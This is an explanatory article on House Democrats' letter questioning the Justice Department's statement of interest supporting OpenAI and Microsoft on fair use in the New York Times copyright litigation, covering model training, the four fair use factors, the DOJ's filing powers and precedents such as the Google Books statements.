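# House Democrats' objection to the Justice Department's statement of interest in the OpenAI copyright case

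## The lawsuit, the government's filing and the letter

In November 2026, a group of House Democrats led by Chellie Pingree of Maine wrote to Attorney General Todd Blanche to object to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), filed in a copyright lawsuit. The department had sided with OpenAI and Microsoft against The New York Times and other publishers and authors, telling a federal court in New York that training language models on copyrighted text is fair use, which means that companies need neither permission nor a licence to do it. According to a draft of the letter reported by Fischer (2026) in *Scoop*, the lawmakers questioned how the department had prepared the statement and asked whether outside companies had influenced it. Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* described a win for the Times as a threat to the AI industry's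 business models, and a win for the two companies as a heavy blow to publishers' control over their work.

### The lawsuit

The New York Times sued OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and its partner Microsoft in December 2023. The Authors Guild, which represents writers, had already sued OpenAI that September, and other suits followed. In April 2025 a dozen similar cases went to a single judge, Sidney Stein of the federal court in Manhattan, according to *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026). The combined proceeding is *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*, No. 25-md-3143. The "md" stands for multidistrict, which means that one judge handles the pre-trial work for related suits from different courts, so a company doesn't have to fight over the same documents in several cities. The suits remain legally separate, so a newspaper could win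 where a novelist loses.

The news plaintiffs include the Times, the New York Daily News, the Chicago Tribune, the digital publisher Ziff Davis, the nonprofit Center for Investigative Reporting and The Intercept. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the publishers' claims cover 10.8 million works. Book authors, including the comedian Sarah Silverman, are also plaintiffs. The Justice Department names only the Times and OpenAI in its statement for simplicity, but adds in a footnote that its legal arguments apply similarly to all the parties, including the book authors.

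The Times makes two complaints. The first is that OpenAI and Microsoft copied its articles in bulk, without asking or paying, to train their models. The second is about outputs, the text that the models give to users. According to ABC News' *Trump administration backs OpenAI in New York Times' copyright case* (2026), an Associated Press report, the Times accuses ChatGPT of sometimes reproducing its articles word for word. It also accuses the companies of using its journalism "to build substitutive products", which people use instead of the newspaper. According to the report, this emphasis on unfair competition sets the Times apart from the book authors.

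OpenAI and Microsoft answer that their models learn from the works and do not reproduce them. OpenAI adds that nobody can own the facts in a news story. It also disputes how often word-for-word copying happens. Its expert found 24 verbatim outputs in 20 million chats, or about one in 830,000, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026), an item on a site that tracks these cases for writers. The figure comes from one side's expert, and even if it is right, it covers only part of the dispute. A chatbot can draw readers away from a newspaper by paraphrasing its reporting, which a count of verbatim passages would miss. The figure also does not bear on the training complaint, which concerns every article the companies copied, whether or not users saw any of its text.

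### How a language model is made, and where the copies arise

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation. In an April 2025 opinion, Judge Stein described the three stages in which a developer makes one, and the U.S. Department of Justice follows that description in its statement. Copyright law is largely about copies, so it helps to follow one newspaper article, say a report on a flood in a river town, through all three stages.

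The first stage is collection. The developer gathers an enormous amount of text and stores it, and a complete copy of the flood report now sits on the developer's machines. (The department also refers to this as the "acquisition" or "pre-training" stage. The last of these names can mislead, because engineers normally use "pretraining" for the first and largest round of training itself. When OpenAI's lawyers write that pretraining is transformative, the training is what they are defending.)

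In the next stage, training, the developer makes further copies of the works in its collection, converts the words into numbers and feeds them through the model. The model receives the first part of a sentence, such as "The river burst its", and predicts the next word. Software compares the prediction with the word the reporter wrote and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, so that "banks" becomes a little more probable next time. Repeated over billions of works, these adjustments leave the model with the statistical patterns of written language, including vocabulary, grammar and a good deal of information about the world. The copies made for training are again complete, and the public never sees them. The finished model does not contain a folder of articles, but models can memorise some passages, particularly ones that occur many times in the training text, which makes verbatim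 outputs possible.

At the output stage, a user types a question and the model generates an answer piece by piece, subject to any filters the developer has added. The wording is usually new. An answer that states in new words that the flood barrier failed at three in the morning conveys a fact, and copyright does not cover facts. The answer is a copy in the legal sense only if it reproduces the reporter's wording or comes very close to it.

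There is little doubt that whole works are copied in the first two stages, out of public view. Any copying at the output stage is occasional and often partial, but anyone can read the result. Much of the legal argument is about whether a court should consider these stages separately or together. The department confines its statement to the training stage and concedes that some outputs might raise different legal questions.

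### Fair use and its four factors

US copyright law gives the owner of a work the exclusive right to reproduce it. The main exception is fair use, set out in the Copyright Act at 17 U.S.C. § 107. Congress listed some typical cases there, such as criticism, news reporting, teaching and research, and told courts to consider four factors. A judge weighs the factors together on the facts of the case, without a set formula, and the party that did the copying must show that it was fair.

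A book review shows how the factors work. A newspaper critic reviews a new 300-page novel and quotes two paragraphs from it.

1. The purpose and character of the use. Courts ask whether the copying is commercial and, above all, whether it is transformative, meaning that it has a new purpose or a new character. The novelist wrote the paragraphs to tell a story, and the critic quotes them to show readers how good or bad the prose is. That is a new purpose. The newspaper earns money from the review, which counts somewhat against the critic.
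2. The nature of the copyrighted work. Copyright protects imaginative writing more strongly than factual writing. A novel is about as imaginative as writing gets, so this one favours the novelist.
3. The amount and substantiality of what the copier took. Two paragraphs out of 300 pages is very little, though the critic would be on weaker ground if those paragraphs were the heart of the book.
4. The effect on the market for the work or on its value. Nobody reads a review as a replacement for the novel. A savage review may well cost the novelist sales, but that harm does not count here. What counts is harm from copies that take the original's place.

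The critic wins easily. Now suppose the same critic photocopies the entire novel for the twelve members of a book club. The members want to read the story, so the copies serve the same purpose as the novel. The critic has also copied the whole work, and each photocopy may replace a sale. The critic would probably lose this time, even though the book is the same. Lawyers therefore speak of use-by-use analysis, in which a court judges each act of copying separately.

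Developers copy whole works to train a language model, but their defenders say the purpose is as far from ordinary reading as a book review's is. The publishers reply that the end product, unlike a review, competes with them. In its statement, the department treats the second and third fair use factors, the nature of the work and the amount copied, as unlikely to matter much and focuses almost entirely on purpose and market effect.

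### The government enters the case

By late summer of 2026, both sides were preparing to ask Stein for summary judgment, a ruling without trial that a judge can give when no important fact is in real dispute. The Justice Department filed its statement of interest three days before those motions. The US government uses such statements to give a court its view on a lawsuit to which it is not a party. Matthew Sag, a law professor who agrees with most of the department's argument, cites the statute behind the filing, 28 U.S.C. § 517, which lets the Attorney General send lawyers to "attend to the interests of the United States" in a pending case. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler wrote in *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation* that this appears to be the federal government's first direct intervention in the copyright cases over AI training.

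The department filed on behalf of the United States, though some early coverage was unclear about this. *Trump Admin Tells Court* (Hurowitz, 2026), published by The Intercept, which is itself one of the plaintiffs, described the department as filing "on behalf of OpenAI". The department took OpenAI's side on training but did not represent the company. The difference matters because the lawmakers want to know how close the department and OpenAI had become.

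Several public bodies come into the story from this point:

- The Justice Department is the federal government's legal arm, and Blanche heads it. The statement carries the names of Stanley Woodward Jr., the Associate Attorney General, Brett Shumate, who runs the Civil Division, and Michael Weisbuch, Woodward's senior counsel.
- The Copyright Office, part of the Library of Congress, registers works and advises on copyright. Its head has the title of Register of Copyrights. President Trump fired the Register, Shira Perlmutter, in 2025, and Perlmutter sued to block the removal.
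- The Patent and Trademark Office, part of the Commerce Department, grants patents, registers trademarks and advises the president on intellectual property, copyright included.
- The House members are all Democrats. Besides Pingree, the draft letter had the signatures of Becca Balint of Vermont, Deborah Ross of North Carolina, Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, and Judy Chu, Jared Huffman and Ro Khanna of California.

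A news story prompted the letter. In September, *Scoop* (Fischer and Flynn, 2026) reported that the statement had surprised both the Copyright Office and the Patent and Trademark Office. The two offices declined to comment and the Justice Department did not respond, so the account rests on anonymous sources whose positions and motives readers cannot check. The reporters work for Axios, which also first reported the letter and discloses that it has a licensing and technology agreement with OpenAI. Any influence from that agreement would probably discourage stories like these.

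### Timeline

The statement's signature block and the court's filing stamp are both dated Tuesday, 1 September 2026. Some press reports give a different day.

- September 2023: The Authors Guild sued OpenAI.
- December 2023: The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft.
- April 2025: A dozen similar cases went to Judge Stein in Manhattan. In the same month Stein issued the opinion that describes the three stages of building a model.
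- May 2025: The Copyright Office released a pre-publication version of its report on generative AI training. President Trump fired Perlmutter.
- 5 January 2026: A judge ruled that OpenAI must hand over 20 million anonymised ChatGPT logs to the plaintiffs, the legal news service Law360 reported.
- 20 March 2026: The White House published the March 2026 framework, a set of legislative recommendations on AI with a passage on copyright.
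- 1 September 2026: The Justice Department filed the statement.
- 2 September 2026: The Times responded that the administration was siding with "a handful of trillion-dollar AI companies" over American creators, in the words that ABC News carried.
- 4 September 2026: The Times, OpenAI and Microsoft presented their motions for summary judgment.
- 19 September 2026: Axios published the report that the statement had surprised the two copyright agencies.
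- 28 September 2026: Five news plaintiffs filed a 21-page response asking Stein to give the statement no weight, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to give the Justice Department's fair-use statement* (2026).
- 23 October 2026: Each side opposed the other's motions. Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments* covers the publishers' half of the exchange.
- Late October 2026: Outsiders to the case filed a wave of amicus briefs, which are briefs from people or groups who are not parties. Harfield (2026), in *Majority of 'In Re*, counted 52 in one week and found that most supported the copyright owners. Harfield wrote for the Copyright Alliance, which filed a brief on the owners' side.
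- 6 November 2026: Stein approved the filing of 56 amicus briefs, by Hendrix's count.
- 17 November 2026: Axios published its account of the draft letter, which asked the department for answers by the end of the month. No Republican had signed. The department did not immediately respond to Axios's request for comment.
- 19 November 2026: Pingree announced the inquiry in a news release, which Targeted News Service carried under a headline naming Pingree, Balint and Ross. Stein had yet to rule on summary judgment, and any trial would come in 2027.

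## What the letter says and asks for

### From the draft to the letter

Most of what is publicly known about the letter's wording comes from a draft. The draft Fischer described on 17 November had seven signatures and was still circulating among colleagues. Pingree planned to send it to Blanche that week. The group had apparently grown by 20 November, the day after Pingree's news release, when Copyhype (2026), a blog that rounds up copyright news, quoted a press report of 12 representatives led by Pingree, Balint and Ross.

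The lawmakers therefore probably sent the letter around 19 November, with five new names if none of the draft's seven dropped out. It is unclear who the new signatories are. The press report's headline refers to "Democratic lawmakers", so it seems no Republican had joined yet.

It is also unclear whether the draft's wording changed. The main complaint about the copyright agencies was kept, since the press report on the 12 members includes it. Targeted News Service's headline for Pingree's release mentions "possible DOJ bias", close to the draft's "potential bias". Beyond that, the draft is the best guide to what Blanche received, and the quotations below come from it.

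The lawmakers wanted answers by the end of November. If the letter went out on the 19th, the department had six working days left, allowing for Thanksgiving, to gather every draft of a 20-page court filing and the documents behind it. It is not clear whether the department answered in time, or at all. It could have replied privately, and the members could have chosen not to release the reply. A missed deadline would not reveal much either, because signing the letter gave the members no power to compel an answer. That takes a subpoena from a committee.

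### The objections

The lawmakers say they are "alarmed" that the department did not consult the Copyright Office or the Patent and Trademark Office before it filed the statement. This is their most specific charge, and a single email could disprove it. (Whether the department had any duty to consult the two offices is a separate legal question.)

The House Democrats' only evidence that the department did not consult the two offices may be the September story by Fischer and Kerry Flynn, whose unnamed sources said that the statement had surprised both offices. If so, the letter adds no new facts on this point. An office could also have given the department its views on AI training in the spring and still been surprised by a filing in September. Fischer and Flynn do go further in their own words, treating as fact that the government had not coordinated its position among the bodies that work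 on copyright.

They also call this "notable, but not shocking", given that Trump had fired the Register of Copyrights and the Register had sued. That suggests the department may have left the Copyright Office out because the administration was already on bad terms with it, rather than because a company asked for this, which is what worries the lawmakers.

The news publishers made a related complaint to Judge Stein in September. According to PayAuthors' summary, they objected that the department did not engage with the Copyright Office's May 2025 report on AI training, including the office's view on copying from pirate sources. This complaint is easier to check than the lawmakers' charge, because anyone can look in the statement for the report's arguments, while consultation happens out of public view. Either complaint could also be true without the other, since the department could have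 read the report closely without consulting the office, or consulted the office and ignored its advice.

The lawmakers next ask why the department intervened when the administration had previously supported letting the courts decide whether training is fair use. Fischer traces that position to the March 2026 framework. The department can easily reply that the court is still deciding, since Stein can reject the department's argument. The lawmakers' objection is stronger if the administration's earlier position meant that the government would stay out of the case, which depends largely on the framework's wording.

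Some critics outside Congress also see a reversal. In a piece quoted by Copyhype, Coke Morgan Stewart, a former deputy director of the Patent and Trademark Office, wrote that the department had broken with the administration's "previously more balanced stance". The publishers also cite the March 2026 framework, but they point to its encouragement of licensing. The lawmakers' reported complaint is narrower because it concerns only who should settle the question.

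The lawmakers also describe the intervention as unusual. That alone is weak evidence of anything improper, because the case is unusual too, and a government with a strong view on AI policy might well choose to enter it. Fischer separately reports that no career antitrust attorneys signed the statement, but does not attribute this point to the lawmakers.

The lawmakers write that the unusual intervention and the failure to consult "altogether raise serious questions about potential bias." This argument has some appeal. Each fact has an innocent explanation, but the department took an unusual step, skipped the government's own copyright experts, and belongs to an administration that had favoured leaving the matter to judges. Together, these facts need more explanation than any one of them would alone.

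The facts are not independent, however. The department filed three days before the parties' summary judgment motions. If it decided late to weigh in before those motions, the rush alone could explain both the missing consultation and the agencies' surprise, and the two facts would count as roughly one piece of evidence.

### What would count as bias

The U.S. Department of Justice plainly took a side, but a statement of interest may openly support one party, so that can't be what the lawmakers mean by bias. The department begins its statement by declaring a strong interest in a robust and competitive AI industry that sets the standard for AI use worldwide, and it cites an executive order that Trump issued in January 2025. The department did not hide its preference for AI developers, which is the administration's stated policy, though voters and members of Congress can dislike that policy.

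The charge goes beyond a policy disagreement only if the department had some other reason for its position, such as favouring a particular company, or let a company do its thinking. If officials studied the question, heard from both industries, and concluded that licensing rules would hold back American AI, that would be an ordinary policy judgment, even if the lawmakers thought it wrong. The charge would apply if officials instead took an argument from a company's lobbyist and put the government's name to it without checking. Because the text filed in court could be identical in both cases, the lawmakers ask for documents that would show how the department produced it.

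The lawmakers assert as fact that the department did not consult the two offices and that the administration had earlier supported leaving the question to the courts. They also judge that the statement "stands to undermine public trust in the impartiality of the DOJ". They do not assert that the department was biased, and they only ask about outside influence. In the reported passages, they do not accuse OpenAI or Microsoft of having written, requested or even seen the statement before the department filed it. Headlines about the letter tend to blur this, and could easily leave readers thinking that the lawmakers had evidence of company involvement.

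### The demands

Fischer reports requests for three kinds of material, along with a set of questions about the department's process for submitting the statement.

The lawmakers want every draft of the statement of interest. The drafts could show when work began, who made changes, and whether an early version took a narrower position than the filed version. The most damaging discovery would be a passage that matched a memo from a company's lawyers word for word.

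Shared ideas would prove much less. Sag notes that much of the department's argument follows the principle of non-expressive use, which holds that copying is fair when it does not pass the author's expression on to readers. Sag adds that he and other scholars have argued for this principle for well over a decade, so a government lawyer could find the whole theory in a law library. Drafts also might not show where the position came from. If a senior official settled it in a conversation and then told the staff to write it up, the first draft would already contain the conclusion.

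They also want the other documents that the department used to develop the statement. These bear most directly on the complaint about consultation. An email asking the Copyright Office for comments would refute that complaint, or the lawmakers would at least have to argue that the consultation was inadequate. A complete set of records with no such email would strongly support the complaint. But the records might be incomplete, because the department would decide which documents it had "used". It might leave out a report that a lawyer read and disagreed with, and a phone call would not be included.

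The remaining request is for the names of any external companies and organisations that supplied legal analyses, briefing materials or other communication related to the statement. If OpenAI appeared on the list, that would prove contact but not that the contact changed anything, since companies routinely send their views to government departments and the department may already have agreed. Dates would help, because a company memo that arrived before the department had formed a view matters more than one that arrived a week before filing. The request as reported covers any outside organisation, so a publisher or writers' group that had lobbied the department would also have to appear, and a list with names from both industries would look much more like ordinary government business.

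Even an empty list would not rule out outside influence, because the request could miss influence that reached the department indirectly. Bloomberg Law's *Big Tech Group Urges Trump to Intervene in AI Copyright Suits* (2025) reported that the Chamber of Progress, an advocacy group backed by large technology companies, had used a public comment to a White House office to ask Trump to direct the Justice and Commerce Departments to intervene in AI copyright class actions. If officials there had passed the idea on, the department could truthfully answer that no outside group had sent it anything. The lawmakers would do better to ask about the White House as well, though their request for all documents used in drafting might turn up some of those communications.

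The letter's questions about process could be its most useful part, depending on their wording, which Fischer does not give in full. The department could state in a page who proposed the filing, who approved it and when. A request for that statement would also be harder to evade than a request for documents, because a later investigation could find any false answer in writing.

### No stated view on fair use

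In the passages that Fischer reports, the lawmakers do not argue that training on copyrighted work is infringement or that the department misread the law. They want answers "so artists and creators can have confidence in the governmental interest in this case". They probably sympathize with creators, since the subtitle of Pingree's release, as Targeted News Service carried it, describes a filing that could affect how artists, writers and other creators receive credit and compensation. But a member could worry about creators' pay and sign this letter while believing that OpenAI should win under the four fair use factors.

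The letter is harder for the department to dismiss because the lawmakers ask who helped write the statement, and a good legal argument does not answer that. Someone who agrees with most of the department's reasoning, as Sag does, could still want to know. But even proof that the process was seriously flawed would not change the strength of the argument about training, which limits what the lawmakers can achieve in the case itself. The publishers went much further and asked Stein to give the statement no weight. According to PayAuthors, they objected that the department wrote it without the parties' evidence, and they contested its claims about the cost of licensing.

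### The signers and the rest of Congress

Several of the seven original signers have an obvious connection to the subject. Pingree co-chairs the Congressional Arts Caucus, an informal group of members who support the arts. In 2013, Chu and a Republican colleague founded the Creative Rights Caucus, a similar group for copyright. Balint and Ross sit on the House Judiciary Committee, which handles copyright legislation and oversees the Justice Department, so they are best placed to pursue the matter. Khanna and Krishnamoorthi sit on the Oversight Committee, the House's main investigative committee. Khanna also represents part of Silicon Valley, so his signature is a little less predictable than the others.

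Balint had already accused the department of giving in to lobbyists. In April, Senator Elizabeth Warren's office announced in *Warren, Klobuchar, Lawmakers Press for New Independent Watchdog Investigation* (2026) that Balint and eight other Democrats had asked the department's acting inspector general to investigate its handling of company mergers. The release referred to a "cesspool of corruption" and political favours. Pingree's draft is far milder. That may be because the lawmakers had less evidence, with no named witness or document about the copyright filing, or because Pingree hoped for a wider group of signers.

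It is unclear whether any members of either party outside the group have publicly responded to the letter. The closest thing to a position from the Judiciary Committee's Democrats came two months before the Justice Department filed its statement. *Ranking Member Raskin's Opening Statement at Subcommittee Hearing on Protecting Creators* (House Judiciary Committee Democrats, 2026) described AI companies as increasingly exploiting creators by using their work without consent or compensation. Jamie Raskin, the committee's senior Democrat, was speaking at a June hearing on piracy held by its subcommittee on intellectual property and AI. Republicans held the majority then and controlled the committee's agenda, so the subject evidently interested some of them too. No Republicans signed the letter, but this may be due more to reluctance to criticise Trump's Justice Department than to their views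 on copyright.

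## How a statement of interest works and how unusual this one was

The lawmakers call the department's intervention unusual, and many people who like the filing agree. Statements of interest are themselves ordinary. The Justice Department filed at least 50 a year in the early 2010s, mostly in cases that few people noticed, and it has filed them in copyright disputes before. Statements that urge a trial judge to treat copying as fair use are much harder to find.

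### The power to file

The Justice Department's power to file a statement of interest comes from 28 U.S.C. § 517, a single sentence that covers suits in both state and federal courts. Its wording about sending lawyers to attend to the interests of the United States dates to 1870, when Congress created the department.

Section 517 contains no test for what counts as an interest. *The Statement of Interest as a Tool in Federal Civil Rights Enforcement* (Zapana, 2017) found that the department had published no guidelines on when to file. The federal appeals court in Washington held in 1986 that it had no standard for reviewing the Attorney General's choice. Some courts require a real federal interest, but that requirement is easy to meet. The department told Stein that it has an interest in a strong AI industry and in courts interpreting federal copyright law correctly. The second interest exists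 in every copyright case. The publishers also could not sue to stop the filing, though they might have been able to sue over an executive order.

A neighbouring section, § 516, makes it harder for other agencies to disagree in public. Unless another law provides otherwise, only Justice Department lawyers may conduct litigation in which the United States "is interested". The Department of Justice's *Assignment Of Responsibilities*, a chapter of the Justice Manual, its handbook for department lawyers, adds that courts may not hear another agency's lawyers in opposition to the United States. One aim in 1870 was for the government to take a single position on the law.

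This makes the complaint about consultation more serious. The Copyright Office had published a different view of AI training in 2025. If it disagreed with the statement, it probably could not file its own brief to tell Stein, so its best chance to change the government's position was before 1 September.

### No permission needed

The department did not need the court's permission to file its statement, unlike the outsiders who sent Stein amicus briefs in October. *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight* (Sag, 2026) explains that the government files these statements as of right. In the statement's first footnote, the department cites a 2017 ruling by a federal court in Florida that § 517 has no time limit and does not require the court's leave, along with two later rulings to similar effect. All three come from trial courts elsewhere, so they do not bind Stein, but a judge who disagreed would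 have to read a condition into § 517 that Congress did not write.

The department has a right to file a statement of interest, but according to Zapana, judges have full discretion over whether to accept one, and they often do when it causes no delay and no unfairness to a party. In 1999 a federal judge in Nevada rejected a statement that arrived after the court had ruled. The department avoided that problem here by filing before the summary judgment motions.

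Judges also expect outsiders to argue only about the law and leave the facts to the parties, who can test each other's evidence. A federal appeals court once called a government brief "improper" because most of it discussed facts that favoured one side. The OpenAI statement is mostly legal argument, but it also comments on the facts. One footnote refers to "a tiny sliver of anomalous reconstructive outputs", and the parties dispute how often ChatGPT reproduces articles.

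Filing the statement did not make the department a party to the case, so if Stein rules against OpenAI, the company can appeal but the department can't. The government could have tried to intervene, which would have made it a party, able to appeal but also bound by the judgment. Filing a statement took far less effort and avoided the risk of being bound.

### Who has to approve one

The department's rules are stricter for appeals than for trial courts. Under the Department of Justice's *Procedure With Respect To Appeals Generally*, another chapter of the Justice Manual, the Solicitor General, who runs the government's cases in the Supreme Court, must authorise every amicus brief that the government files in an appellate court. Under the regulation behind the rule, reproduced in FindLaw's *§ 28.0.20 General functions*, the Solicitor General makes these decisions "in consultation with each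 agency or official concerned".

Zapana found no matching requirement for trial courts. The choice there belongs to the Attorney General, who has delegated most civil litigation to the head of the Civil Division. The division's duties include copyright litigation in the federal courts, according to *§ 0.45 General functions* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. The Justice Manual describes only a short procedure for amicus briefs in cases between private parties. The local US attorney, the department's chief lawyer in the district, tells the Civil Division about a case that raises a question of federal law. If the department files a brief, the Civil Division sends the US attorney a copy.

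These published rules do not require anyone to show a draft to the Solicitor General or another agency. The department could therefore have filed the statement without warning either copyright office and still have followed the rules, although another law might require consultation. It is unclear whether Blanche personally approved the statement or left the approval to Woodward or Shumate.

The difference between the two sets of rules could matter if Stein rules for the publishers and OpenAI appeals. To repeat its argument to the appeals court, the department would need the Solicitor General's authorisation, and the Copyright Office would be an obvious agency to consult.

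The published rules also don't cover requests from outsiders, which are common. Zapana cites a New York Times report that civil rights groups had "flooded" the department with requests for statements of interest, and notes that the public did not know which groups had asked or which had succeeded. Zapana also warns that corporations and wealthy individuals might start asking too. If a technology company did ask for the OpenAI statement, both the request and its secrecy would fit an established practice. The lawmakers could reasonably answer that the secrecy has always been a bad practice.

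### The names on the statement

Fischer and Flynn stressed that no career antitrust lawyers had signed the statement, "unlike many" others. Career lawyers are civil servants who usually stay on when the president changes, so their signatures can reassure readers that a filing is not purely political.

The lack of an antitrust signature is weak evidence. The eCFR's *§ 0.40 General functions* assigns the Antitrust Division amicus briefs in private antitrust cases, but the Times is suing for copyright infringement. The statement does make a competition argument, that licensing fees would leave only the largest companies able to train models, and an antitrust lawyer might have had something useful to add. But a copyright filing from the Civil Division doesn't need an antitrust signature.

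Fischer and Flynn thought of antitrust lawyers because they recalled the department's settlement with Live Nation and Ticketmaster, which a small group of department lawyers decided on. The Wall Street Journal reported that the career lawyers on that case learned of the settlement when the court did. It is therefore fair to wonder who knew about the OpenAI statement in advance, but what happened in the Live Nation case doesn't show who did.

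The Justice Manual assigns copyright infringement suits to the Civil Division's Commercial Litigation Branch, but nobody from that branch is named on the statement. Under the manual, US attorneys normally don't handle copyright cases, which would explain why the US attorney in Manhattan isn't named either. Of the three people who are named, Woodward, the department's third-ranking official, and Shumate are presidential appointees. The third, Weisbuch, is Woodward's senior counsel and signed the statement.

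Shumate's signature is to be expected under the rules. It is not clear whether Weisbuch is a political appointee or a career lawyer. Jobs in the offices of senior officials often go to appointees, but career lawyers sometimes take them on loan. It's therefore possible that no career lawyer signed. Sag had a similar reaction to the names, writing that the filing "doesn't feel like a routine submission", but admitted not knowing whether such signatures were normal.

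Signatures don't reliably show who did the work, though. Career copyright lawyers may have written most of the statement and left their superiors to sign it, or they may have refused to sign it or never heard of it. Woodward publicly called the statement "historic", so the leadership may have wanted its own names on it. The drafts that the lawmakers requested could help settle this, especially if they came with the emails used to circulate them.

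### The disclaimer in footnote 2

The U.S. Department of Justice writes in the statement's second footnote that the government does not contend that it authorised or consented to any of the activities in the lawsuit, or that they were for the benefit of the United States. The footnote cites 28 U.S.C. § 1498.

That law determines who pays when somebody infringes a patent or copyright on the government's behalf. Suppose the Army hires a contractor to produce a training manual and agrees that the contractor may copy diagrams from a copyrighted textbook. The textbook's publisher can't sue the contractor for that copying and must instead sue the United States in the Court of Federal Claims, a court in Washington that hears money claims against the government. The publisher can win compensation there, paid by taxpayers, but cannot get an order to stop the copying.

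The statement might otherwise have given OpenAI the start of such a defence. The department argues at length that American AI development serves national security, including by helping officials to analyse intelligence. OpenAI's lawyers could have quoted those passages to argue that the company had copied at least some articles for the government and with its approval. That argument would have been unlikely to succeed, because helping the country in a general way is different from doing a job for the government. But the potential damages are large enough to justify a footnote. Statutory damages for infringement normally start at $750 a work, so they would total at least $8.1 billion if all 10.8 million works in the publishers' claims qualified.

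The department sometimes accepts this kind of responsibility. In 2023, in a patent suit over Moderna's Covid vaccine, it filed a statement of interest saying that the government had consented to the use of the invention for doses under a federal contract, and that the claim over those doses should be brought against the United States. In the OpenAI case, it supports the company's legal argument but declines to share liability. The footnote is also consistent with the department not representing OpenAI, though it isn't evidence for or against private contacts between them.

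### How common these filings are

The best available count ends in 2015. Zapana searched court records and legal databases and found 614 cases since 1925 in which the government filed a statement in a trial court without becoming a party. Most involved clearly federal interests. Federal property, contracts, records or employees were the subject of 310 cases, and foreign policy was the subject of another 156. Zapana put 124 cases in a newer category, mostly about civil rights, and almost half of those 124 concerned disability rights.

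At least 213 of the 614 cases date from 2012 to 2015, or about 53 a year. Plaintiffs filed about 272,000 civil suits in the federal trial courts in 2013, so there was very roughly one statement for every 5,000 new suits. The true rate was probably higher, since Zapana warned that the search had missed some filings, particularly older ones and those in state courts. Even so, most lawsuits never get a statement of interest. If the lawmakers mean only that this one was unusual in that sense, the same is true of every statement of interest.

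Statements of interest rarely concern copyright, but the department has filed one in a copyright case before. Zapana cites *Fonovisa v. Alvarez*, a 2006 case in Texas in which the department sided with the copyright owner and opposed the defendant's attempt to have the suit thrown out.

It is also normal for these statements to surprise the parties. According to Zapana, the government has filed them anywhere from days to years after a suit began, in one case about eight years. The Times's suit against OpenAI was less than three years old when the government filed its statement. How often these statements surprise the government's own copyright experts is a separate question that Zapana's count does not cover.

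### The Google Books statements

The closest comparison is a case in the same courthouse, where authors and publishers sued Google in 2005 for scanning millions of books. The two sides later agreed to a settlement that would have let Google sell access to many out-of-print books unless the copyright owners opted out. The settlement needed a judge's approval because it would bind owners who had not helped negotiate it. The department filed two statements about it with Judge Denny Chin.

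The first, the Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States of America* (2009), advised Chin not to approve the settlement as it stood. The department doubted that the settlement complied with class action, copyright and antitrust law. It praised the goal of making old books more accessible, but said that changing the rights to millions of works was normally a job for Congress.

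Chin was expecting the filing. The Antitrust Division had written to the court, and Chin had then given the government more than two months to submit its views, according to a covering letter from Clopper (2009), an assistant US attorney. The department had also discussed its concerns with the parties. By contrast, the OpenAI statement "stunned" people in the industry, according to NOTUS's *‘Darn Unusual’ DOJ Filing Has the Trump Administration on Different Path*.

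The two statements also differ in the jobs held by the lawyers they name. The cover of the 2009 statement lists a deputy head of the Antitrust Division; Preet Bharara, the US attorney in Manhattan; and Clopper, who held an ordinary litigating post. Antitrust lawyers had reason to be there because the settlement raised antitrust problems and their division was investigating it. Clopper is the more useful comparison because nobody named on the OpenAI statement holds a similar job.

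It is unclear whether the Copyright Office helped to write the 2009 statement, but the department cited then-Register Marybeth Peters's testimony to the House Judiciary Committee, so its lawyers had at least used the office's public views. In 2026 the department cited the office's report on AI training to reject it, and called the Register's reasoning "threadbare". Government lawyers may disagree with the Register, but the disagreement makes it more surprising that the department apparently didn't talk to the office first.

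Google and the plaintiffs rewrote much of the deal. In its *Statement of Interest of the United States of America* (2010), the Department of Justice welcomed the changes but still called the use of a class action for this purpose "a bridge too far". It relied on the principle that copyright owners generally control whether and how others exploit their works. Chin rejected the revised settlement in March 2011, for reasons that overlapped heavily with the department's. Hundreds of other people and groups had filed comments, many of them hostile, so it is hard to know how much the government's view influenced his decision.

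These statements show that the department has entered a big copyright case in this court before, opposing a technology company's plans without obvious harm to its own reputation. They are a weaker precedent for what it did in 2026, because Chin had to protect absent authors and had good reason to want a neutral opinion. Stein is hearing from two well-funded sides, and OpenAI and Microsoft had little need for help explaining fair use. The department also did not ask Chin to decide whether Google's scanning was fair use, because the only question then was whether to approve the settlement.

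### More recent statements

The department had already joined the Federal Trade Commission in filing a statement of interest in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which also involved Microsoft, in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The two agencies explained the antitrust rules on people who serve on the boards of competing companies, but took no position on whether anyone had broken them. That filing was much more cautious than the one on fair use, and both agencies enforce the law they were explaining.

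Fischer and Flynn point to two other filings by the department. In 2025 it supported an antitrust claim by Children's Health Defense, a group known for opposing vaccines, against several news outlets. In September 2026, about two weeks after the OpenAI filing, it backed Paramount Skydance's request that a court make state attorneys general post a bond while they sued to block its purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery. Fischer and Flynn see a pattern of efforts to influence legal cases about the media.

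Both cases concern antitrust, so they don't show how the department normally handles copyright, and two examples that reporters picked out are weak evidence of a pattern. But if this administration regularly files statements in media cases, the OpenAI one was less unusual than the lawmakers suggest. It might also be more worrying, because a habit of helping favoured companies would be worse than a single odd filing. The letter would be stronger if the lawmakers dropped the word "unusual" and asked how the department chooses its cases.

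### The government's usual side in copyright cases

The strongest argument that the statement was unusual concerns the side the department took. NOTUS reports that the department had favoured copyright owners for years. Brandon Butler, who runs Re:Create, a coalition of libraries and public interest groups that supports fair use, called the department's open disagreement with the Copyright Office "a big change from previous administrations". Adam Eisgrau of the Chamber of Progress, the technology group that had asked the White House for an intervention like this, called it "darn unusual", if not unprecedented, and could not remember another case in which the government had so plainly told a court what it thought about fair use.

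Some of the evidence for the old pattern is thin. NOTUS's main example is Donald Verrilli, who represented the film studio MGM in a famous file-sharing case before becoming President Obama's Solicitor General, but his work for a former client doesn't show much about government policy.

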